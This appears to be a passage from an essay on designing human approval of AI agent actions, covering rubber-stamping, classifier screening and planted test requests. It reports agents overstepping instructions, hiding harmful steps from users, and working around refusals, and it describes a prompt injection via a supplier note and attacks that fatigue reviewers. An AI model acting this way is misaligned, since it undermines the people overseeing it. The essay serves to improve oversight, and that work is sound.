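The approval rate does not distinguish between these two people. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent, and a rate of 97 percent would suggest too much caution.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they do push back on some of its requests. But rejecting a plan may just mean wanting a different approach, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command to list some files. The gap between 39 percent and 3 percent therefore doesn't measure attention either.

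Many agents also let users turn off approval requests or automate the answers, so the approval rate leaves out people who have stopped answering themselves.

A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

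Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers whose trust had grown for good reasons would have approved more but kept inspecting just as closely. But comments don't measure how closely reviewers inspect, since a careful reviewer has less to comment on when the code is better, and the code may have improved because the agents were updated during the study. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out real improvement.

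Their timing data are hard to interpret too. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions sat in a longer queue. Response time is useful mainly when it is too short for the person to have read the request, such as half a second for a long command. A response time of a minute doesn't show that they read it, because they may have been doing something else.

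### Requests that people should refuse

To tell whether people approve requests because they aren't paying attention or because the requests deserve approval, researchers need requests whose right answer they already know. They can then compare how often people approve harmful requests and harmless ones. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes testing reviewers this way during their normal work, by giving them incorrect proposals that the system blocks before they can take effect.

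In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The table gives the results for people who had to approve each action through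 an ordinary prompt.

| Study | Requests to refuse | Share of those approved | Share of other requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 86% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 55% | 92% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 40% | 94% |

People in the two smaller studies approved harmful or excessive requests much less often than other requests, so they weren't approving at random, but they still approved about half of the bad ones. They also saw bad requests often enough to learn to expect them, which gave them an advantage over ordinary users. The testers in Anthropic's study saw only one bad request, which is closer to ordinary use, but they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose.

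Yan's results also show that people can approve an unwise action without being careless. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People who weren't reading would have approved both about equally. Many probably thought the call was a good idea, in which case the study counts something they wanted as a failure. The 34 people spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

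A person may also read a request carefully and still lack the information to judge it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead it to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a similar problem with coding agents, whose prompts show a command but not its effect on the user's files. If the command runs a script, the user who approves it is also approving everything in the script.

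Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information helps, with 20 people using each of four designs.

| What the request showed | Harmful approved | Harmless approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
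| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The extra information seems to have helped, although the last design's advantage over the log could be due to chance. But someone who answers 100 requests a day would spend about 64 minutes on them with the third design, up from 27 with the first. People also rated the two most detailed designs as much more demanding. Few would keep up that effort for requests that are nearly always harmless.

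### How people stop reading

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that recurs without consequence. Computer security researchers have studied it for years in warnings and consent boxes. After people read the first few boxes and find nothing wrong, they learn to recognize similar ones and click through without reading. A 2010 study by Böhme and Köpsell, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that people accept consent boxes more automatically when they resemble familiar boilerplate. Once they have this habit, people also click through a rare dangerous request, because it arrives in the same box. The new Autopilot drivers who treated the first prompt as a cue to tug the wheel may have learned to do so in much the same way.

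Habituation, fatigue and justified trust can each raise the approval rate. A break might relieve fatigue, while a person with justified trust checks less because the agent has proved reliable. Whatever the reason for checking less, a planted request can show whether the person is still able to notice danger.

Anthropic's experiment provides some evidence that people become less likely to refuse dangerous commands as a session goes on. Testers refused about 17 percent of those that appeared early, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Either habituation or fatigue could explain the drop. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster and less careful from the start. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared,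 which would have reduced this problem.

Some developers describe the same decline in themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skimmed them and 21 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 77 percent said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so many people apparently save their attention for the requests that seem riskiest. This is reasonable, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

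Respondents to such surveys probably overstate how attentive they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. Participants often missed these defects while highly confident, and some ran checks that could not have revealed the problem. They readily noticed faulty work when a test visibly failed. Asking people whether they are paying attention is therefore a poor way to find out whether they would catch a mistake.

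Experience may also change how people supervise agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's measurements of its own users, which show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be moving from checking every step to stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers another explanation for part of the rise in automatic approval. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and some users may have taken a while to switch to the settings they already preferred.

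Interrupting an agent can work well during a long task if the person is watching, but an agent can delete a folder before anyone can stop it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary.

### Letting software screen the actions

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic screening the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable mode called Auto-review.

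Anthropic's version lets routine steps, such as reading files or editing them within the project, run without a check. A separate AI model, called a classifier, decides whether to allow or block every other action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might be persuasive but wrong. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

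Like a wheel sensor, the classifier involves a trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases of agents overstepping their instructions. A fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions. A slower second stage re-examined only the actions the first had flagged and cut that rate to 0.4 percent, but with both stages the system missed 17 percent of the real oversteps.

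The strongest argument for screening commands with a classifier is that people catch fewer of the dangerous ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and did no worse late in a session. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked and caught only six that it missed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone.

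Anthropic designed the classifier, ran the comparison and sells the product, so an independent replication would be valuable. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so 89 percent is probably too optimistic for subtler cases. But these objections can't easily explain such a large gap. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users had chosen their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with screening.

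Some developers want to combine the two methods. The Singapore Consensus cites Microsoft's argument that an agent should ask for a person's approval only when an action is high-impact or uncertain. This would remove most of the requests that lead reviewers to stop reading what they are asked to approve.

### The case for a person

People who want human approval can point out that in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant, but the classifier has to infer it from a few messages. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions affecting high-stakes production systems.

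Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people need to supervise agents while the agents work, because developers can't test every sequence of actions in advance and some mistakes are irreversible. But they don't defend how most products now ask for approval. They extend Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to agents, and want developers to treat a supervisor's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. They also warn of a feedback loop if developers train models on users' responses, because careless approvals can teach the next model that bad actions are acceptable.

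Some evidence suggests that human supervision helps. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that in most of its tasks, people supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs, often because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page.

Some users want to decide for themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22 percent refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. In Yan's study, 35 people set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Choosing to be asked did not make them stricter, and when the requests came, they approved two-thirds of the excessive ones.

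Attackers can also exploit human approval. The Singapore Consensus cites work by Google DeepMind on attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. In a car, the person who defeats a hands-on prompt is normally the driver, not an outside attacker.

Much of the disagreement is about whether people would review more carefully if agents asked less often. Yan's study gives an early hint that they would not. In one version, an AI model approved eight routine actions and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven excessive ones. People approved 46 percent of those seven, compared with 40 percent when they decided on all 18 actions. But 18 decisions may be too few for anyone to tire of answering, so the benefit of asking less often might appear only after weeks of use.

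## Designing recurring confirmation for an AI agent

An agent's designer has to decide how often it asks for confirmation, even though nobody yet knows whether people would review more carefully if it asked less often. The designer must also choose what counts as an answer, what the agent does if nobody answers, and how to tell whether anyone was paying attention. Carmakers have already made these choices for hands-on-wheel prompts, sometimes badly. How much an agent designer can borrow from them depends on how supervising an agent differs from supervising a driver-assistance system.

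### Supervising a car and supervising an agent

A driver may have a second or two to deal with a hazard, while someone reviewing an agent's request often has minutes and can sometimes ask a colleague. The agent's designer can therefore ask the reviewer for a judgement that tugging a wheel could not convey, such as whether a file should go to a particular customer.

Recurring confirmation is harder to design for agents than for cars because one person may supervise several agents at once. A driver supervises one car, but Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four agent sessions open and checks in when necessary. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), people felt comfortable supervising an average of 5.7 out of six coding agents with a dashboard, compared with 4.2 without it. These figures don't measure how many mistakes people would catch. *Risks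 and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, warns that oversight can become saturated before people have a chance to intervene.

A driver who looks up can see the road, but a person reviewing an agent's action often sees only a description of it, which the agent may have written. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web agent to order a pizza. One user believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, when the cart held only two.

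Agents can also make a more serious omission by not telling the user that a step would cause harm. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks in which information on another page showed that the requested step would be harmful. Across three sets of runs, agents took the harmful step without telling the user in 14.5 to 76.7 percent of cases, and took it and told the user in less than 2 percent. An approval based on the agent's own account therefore has the same weakness as a driver check that relaxes whenever the car's software classifies the traffic as safe.

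### What the reviewer has to do

A good camera check at least makes drivers look towards the road. By analogy, an approval should require something that the reviewer can do only after looking at the action. In one version of this, described in the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can return control to a person, who changes the action's details or adds information before it runs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest having reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or asking them at high-stakes moments what assumption their approval rests on.

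The idea that such steps help people catch more harmful actions by agents is conjecture. Reviewers may learn to fill in a box as automatically as Bainbridge's operators wrote down numbers. Making people wait before they can answer may not be enough either. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite an earlier experiment in which people still missed rare targets more often than common ones despite an imposed delay.

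In an experiment with AI agents by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer harmful actions when the request explained the consequence. Their design takes that explanation from a separate monitor, which records the commands the agent runs and the sources of every file it creates. In the earlier case of the copied invoices, the request would show where the attachment came from, whatever the agent had called it. The approval also covers only the exact action on the screen, so the agent cannot use approval for one recipient to write to another. Salerno and colleagues would have the request also state whether the user could undo the action.

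Clearer displays do not always lead to better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The participants found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. In Hossain and colleagues' study, explaining the consequence worked no better than a plain log when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each design. A summary should therefore link to the records behind it and show where records are missing.

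### When to ask

Unlike prompts at fixed intervals, prompts that follow a driver's long look away from the road don't interrupt attentive drivers. The equivalent for an agent is to request confirmation based on what it is about to do, rather than after a set number of steps, such as ten. This is an inference from cars, though Anthropic's results on screening provide some support for it.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, two of them harmful. Under full review, a person has to approve every action and catches 20 percent of the harmful ones, or 0.4 a day. Under screened review, software checks every action and sends only the suspicious ones to the person. If the software flags 90 percent of the harmful actions, the person sees 1.8 of them a day. Screened review then stops more harmful actions than full review only if the person catches more than about 22 percent (0.4 ÷ 1.8) of the harmful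 actions they see.

The same calculation works for other assumptions. Dividing the catch rate under full review by the share of harmful actions that the software flags gives the catch rate that screened review has to beat on flagged actions. The number of harmful actions cancels out. The table shows the resulting rates.

| Catch rate under full review | Software flags 90% of harmful actions | Software flags 60% | Software flags 30% |
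|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 6% | 8% | 17% |
| **20%** | 22% | 33% | 67% |
| **50%** | 56% | 83% | Cannot win |
| **80%** | 89% | Cannot win | Cannot win |

Screened review cannot stop more harmful actions than unscreened review if the software flags a smaller share of them than the person would have caught alone. With good software, the person needs to catch only a slightly larger share of the harmful actions they see, now that they have less to review. Someone who still caught exactly 20 percent would stop 0.36 harmful actions a day instead of 0.4.

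There is some reason to expect that they would. Suppose the software also flags 5 percent of the 198 harmless actions, or about ten a day. The person then gets about 12 requests instead of 200, and roughly one in seven is harmful, up from one in 100. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of targets when only 2 percent of images contain one than when half do, partly because they look at fewer objects in each image.

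Two experiments with agents fit this pattern. People refused a much larger share of harmful requests in Hossain and colleagues' study, where such requests were common, than in Anthropic's, where they were rare. But the two studies differed in many other ways, and Yan's small experiment suggests the opposite.

With Anthropic's figures (13.6 percent for people and 89 percent for the software) instead of the invented ones, screened review works better if people catch more than about 15 percent of flagged actions. Screening also gives people time to look properly. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' study, 200 plain prompts would take about 54 minutes a day, while 12 requests that explain the consequence would take less than seven minutes.

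An alternative to screened review is automatic blocking, in which the software stops every action it flags without asking anyone. This would prevent 1.8 harmful actions a day but also block about ten harmless ones. A person reviewing the same flagged actions could prevent as many harmful ones only by catching them all. The reviewer's job is therefore to let the harmless actions through, and they sometimes let a harmful one through as well.

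A designer should therefore ask people only about flagged actions that have a good chance of being legitimate. Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to go ahead has to switch modes or run the command personally.

Neither screened review nor automatic blocking stops the 0.2 harmful actions a day that the software fails to flag. A reviewer could carefully examine 20 randomly chosen unflagged actions each day. They would find a harmful one only about every 47 days, too rarely to prevent much harm, but over a year they might learn from the count that the software was missing far more than its maker believed.

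### What silence should mean

If nobody answers a confirmation request, an agent should normally leave the action undone, as the UN rules require of a car that has proposed a lane change. Not acting is less risky for an agent than for a moving car, since an email that waits overnight rarely does any harm. This is a fairly safe inference from the rules for cars.

Failing closed is riskier when the agent stops halfway through a job. If it pauses for approval after moving half of a company's customer records to a new system, staff may be working from two incomplete sets until someone answers. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's private files, which a saved copy can restore, from changes to outside systems. Those changes remain after the agent stops, and other people may already have acted on them. Reversing them takes a further action, such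 as refunding a payment.

The reversal can fail too. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that if an attempt to undo something times out, the agent does not know whether it worked. Retrying a refund, for example, might then pay the customer twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rolling back an agent's decisions the rarest capability it examined, and found reversing outside effects even rarer.

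An agent should therefore do all the preparation it safely can, ask before the first step it cannot reverse, and finish the whole batch once it has approval. If a long job needs several approvals, the designer should choose stopping points that leave everything in working order, much as a car with an unresponsive driver tries to reach the emergency lane before stopping. This advice follows from how computer systems fail, but nobody appears to have compared such designs in a trial. Like a moving car, an agent that continuously controls something, such as the cooling in a data centre, needs a safe fallback instead of a simple stop.

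Some designs treat silence as consent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a policy with three levels of risk. The agent takes routine, reversible actions without asking. For medium-risk actions, such as putting an email in the user's drafts folder, it notifies the user and proceeds unless the user cancels within a short time, perhaps 30 seconds. For high-risk, irreversible or expensive actions, it waits for explicit approval. The 30-second window is reasonable only for actions that the user could easily undo the next day, because a user who is at lunch will not see the notification in time.

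Refusals also need a clear effect. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that after they refused several requests, the agent continued by another route. The developer could not tell whether it was still staying within the intended limit. A refusal should therefore cover an outcome, such as sending data outside the company, and not just one way of achieving it.

### Answers without attention

Since drivers can answer every prompt without watching the road, carmakers have turned to cameras that track their eyes. A driver who never looks at the road is clearly not supervising, but eye tracking may not carry over to agents, because a reviewer can stare at the right line of code without seeing what is wrong with it. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded the gaze of 36 people as they checked an agent's code, and found that general patterns of eye movement did not reliably show whether someone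 would resolve a hidden defect.

The time people spent on a task was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the gap overstates how much longer careful checking took. Confidence was a much worse guide, since people rated theirs at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left the defect in place.

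Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviewers take longer over more complex actions and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and giving long runs of approvals a second look. How well these signals would identify careless reviewers of agents is still conjecture. A run of approvals is easy to misread because, if one request in 100 is harmful on average, a perfect reviewer will approve 100 in a row more than a third of the time.

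Many agents also come with a setting that turns off confirmation prompts altogether, whereas a Tesla owner who wanted no prompts had to buy a defeat device. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 problem reports and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session.

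A designer judging a confirmation check should count the users it drives away. If a stricter check drives away the most impatient people, the remaining reviewers will look more careful on average, even if nobody has changed how they review.

### Test requests with known answers

The planted requests that researchers use to study approvals could also serve as a routine check on whether reviewers are paying attention. The evidence for this use comes mainly from airports.

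Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing baggage scanners that showed security staff fictional guns and other threats at random. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) says that many countries now require such systems. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the software added a threat. If it did, the screener inspects the bag again without the added image.

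Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport, where 728 screeners saw nearly 1.2 million test images. The system added a test image to about 3 percent of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners found 79 percent of those hidden in baggage. Screeners who did better on the test images were more likely to find the real items. But screeners found a higher share of the test images than of the real items, so a score of 90 percent on the test images does not mean that someone will catch 90 percent of real threats.

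The number of tests needed depends on how fine a distinction the designer wants to make. Five tests are often enough to tell a careful reviewer who catches 80 percent of harmful requests from a careless one who catches 20 percent. If at least three catches count as a pass, the careful reviewer passes 94 percent of the time and the careless one 6 percent. Telling 80 percent from 60 percent with about the same accuracy takes nearly 60 tests.

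Comparing real screeners takes even more tests, because most screeners perform fairly well and the images vary in difficulty. The reliability of scores is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed, on average, 125 tests for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. A reliability of 0.7 may be enough to compare groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the screener.

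In the invented example, adding tests at the airport's rate would give a person under full review about six tests a day, or 60 in two working weeks. A person under screened review gets only 12 requests a day, and at one test a day, 60 tests would take about three months. Screening therefore makes the job easier but makes it harder to assess each reviewer. The designer can still compare two versions of the interface by pooling results from many people.

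Tests can also improve detection. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T that appeared in only 10 percent of displays. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the researchers added 50 test displays with feedback. In a later experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared in the tests. A reviewer whose tests all involve deleted files may therefore get better at noticing deletions but not leaks.

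There are costs besides the time that tests take:

- Reviewers may learn to recognise tests. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought that about a third of the test images looked unrealistic.
- Screeners who meet threats only as tests may assume that a bag is safe once they know it contains no test image. Reviewers of agents could make the same mistake.
- Mitchell and colleagues call this kind of monitoring a form of workplace surveillance, since an employer could reuse the results to judge performance.
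- Reviewers may aim for the score instead of good decisions. Someone who refuses everything will pass every test, so the designer must also count the legitimate requests that reviewers refuse.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed tests with a break, a change of task or more training. A designer could also require a second person to approve the riskiest actions until the reviewer does better. This would be similar to a lockout in a driver-assistance system, but whether it would work is conjecture.

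### Testing the whole arrangement

Even excellent reviewers cannot stop a harmful action that the agent never asks about. Airports have a similar problem. Buser and colleagues conclude that test images cannot replace attempts to smuggle real items, because the smuggling attempts also test hand searches and other parts of the checkpoint. The equivalent test for an agent is to give it tasks with hidden traps in a copy of its working environment and count the harmful actions that take effect.

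Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor in this way, without human reviewers. With blocking turned off, two agents carried out harmful actions in 52 and 58 of 120 malicious runs. When the monitor blocked everything it classified as a violation or could not assess, the numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed only four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. But when the monitor's records were incomplete, blocking every action it could not assess cut the completion rate for harmless runs to 77 percent, a drop that a designer would miss by measuring only the harm prevented.

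The developer should repeat these tests whenever it changes the model, the screening threshold or the wording of requests, since Tesla's later adjustments showed that a company can easily alter a safety remedy after release. It should also give each new design to a random half of users first, then compare the two groups on harmful actions, blocked legitimate work and the number of people who turn the check off. This advice is inferred from NHTSA's difficulty in judging Tesla's recall, but agent developers could follow it more easily than carmakers because agents take many more recordable actions than cars have crashes.

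### Whether the comparison with cars holds

Numerical limits from driving don't carry over to reviewing an agent's work, even if other lessons might, because a driver does one continuous task while a reviewer makes separate decisions about different things. A designer can't use a five-second limit on looking away from the road to decide how often an agent should ask for approval. The results on eye movements also suggest that a remedy can work in cars and fail elsewhere.

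The central lesson no longer depends on the analogy with driving, because experiments with agents have also found that people keep approving after they have stopped checking properly. For approvals of single actions, baggage screening is probably a better model than driving, since a screener also sees a stream of separate items, nearly all harmless, and has to decide about each one. Driving remains the closer model for watch mode, where the question is whether a person is following a continuous activity.

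### Whether every request becomes a habit

A more damaging objection is that people will come to answer any recurring request out of habit, however well it is designed. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused far fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people resolved a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those numbers are small, but the alertness that follows a visible failure may fade after a single success.

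Habit does not always stop people from checking carefully. Airport screeners still found most of the hidden items in covert tests, but they work under conditions that few users of agents share. They receive regular tests and training, and according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets them inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Checking is also their job, whereas most people who approve an agent's requests are trying to get something else done.

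The objection is largely correct for those people. A designer should rarely ask them for confirmation and should rely mainly on limits that work without anyone's attention, such as denying the agent access to the company's live database.

### Who is responsible for an approval

Asking for approval can also shift responsibility to someone who has no real means of exercising it. In the invented example, under full review, the person approves 1.6 harmful actions a day, or 400 in a year of 250 working days, and the company would have a record of their consent to each one. Mitchell and colleagues say that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who have hardly any of the tools they need to do it well. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think that lists and summaries of an agent's steps can create "an illusion of accountability". Mütze makes a similar complaint about drivers of Level 2 cars.

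This objection is valid for many current designs, and better requests only partly answer it. It would be unfair to blame a reviewer for approving something if the request hid the relevant facts or if 200 other requests were waiting. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend choosing a reviewer who does not benefit from the approval. A large company can do this, but a person using an agent alone cannot, because they want it to finish the job. Where nobody can review an action properly, the developer should either block it or let it run and accept responsibility for the result.

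In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA concluded that the system's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged, even though Tesla had always told them they were responsible. The agency also said that Level 2 cars should have checks that suit both the system and what drivers expect of it. Tesla could be at fault for a check that did not detect inattention even if the driver was also at fault for not watching the road. An AI developer that knows its users approve most dangerous requests is in a similar position, and should not count their approval as an adequate safeguard.
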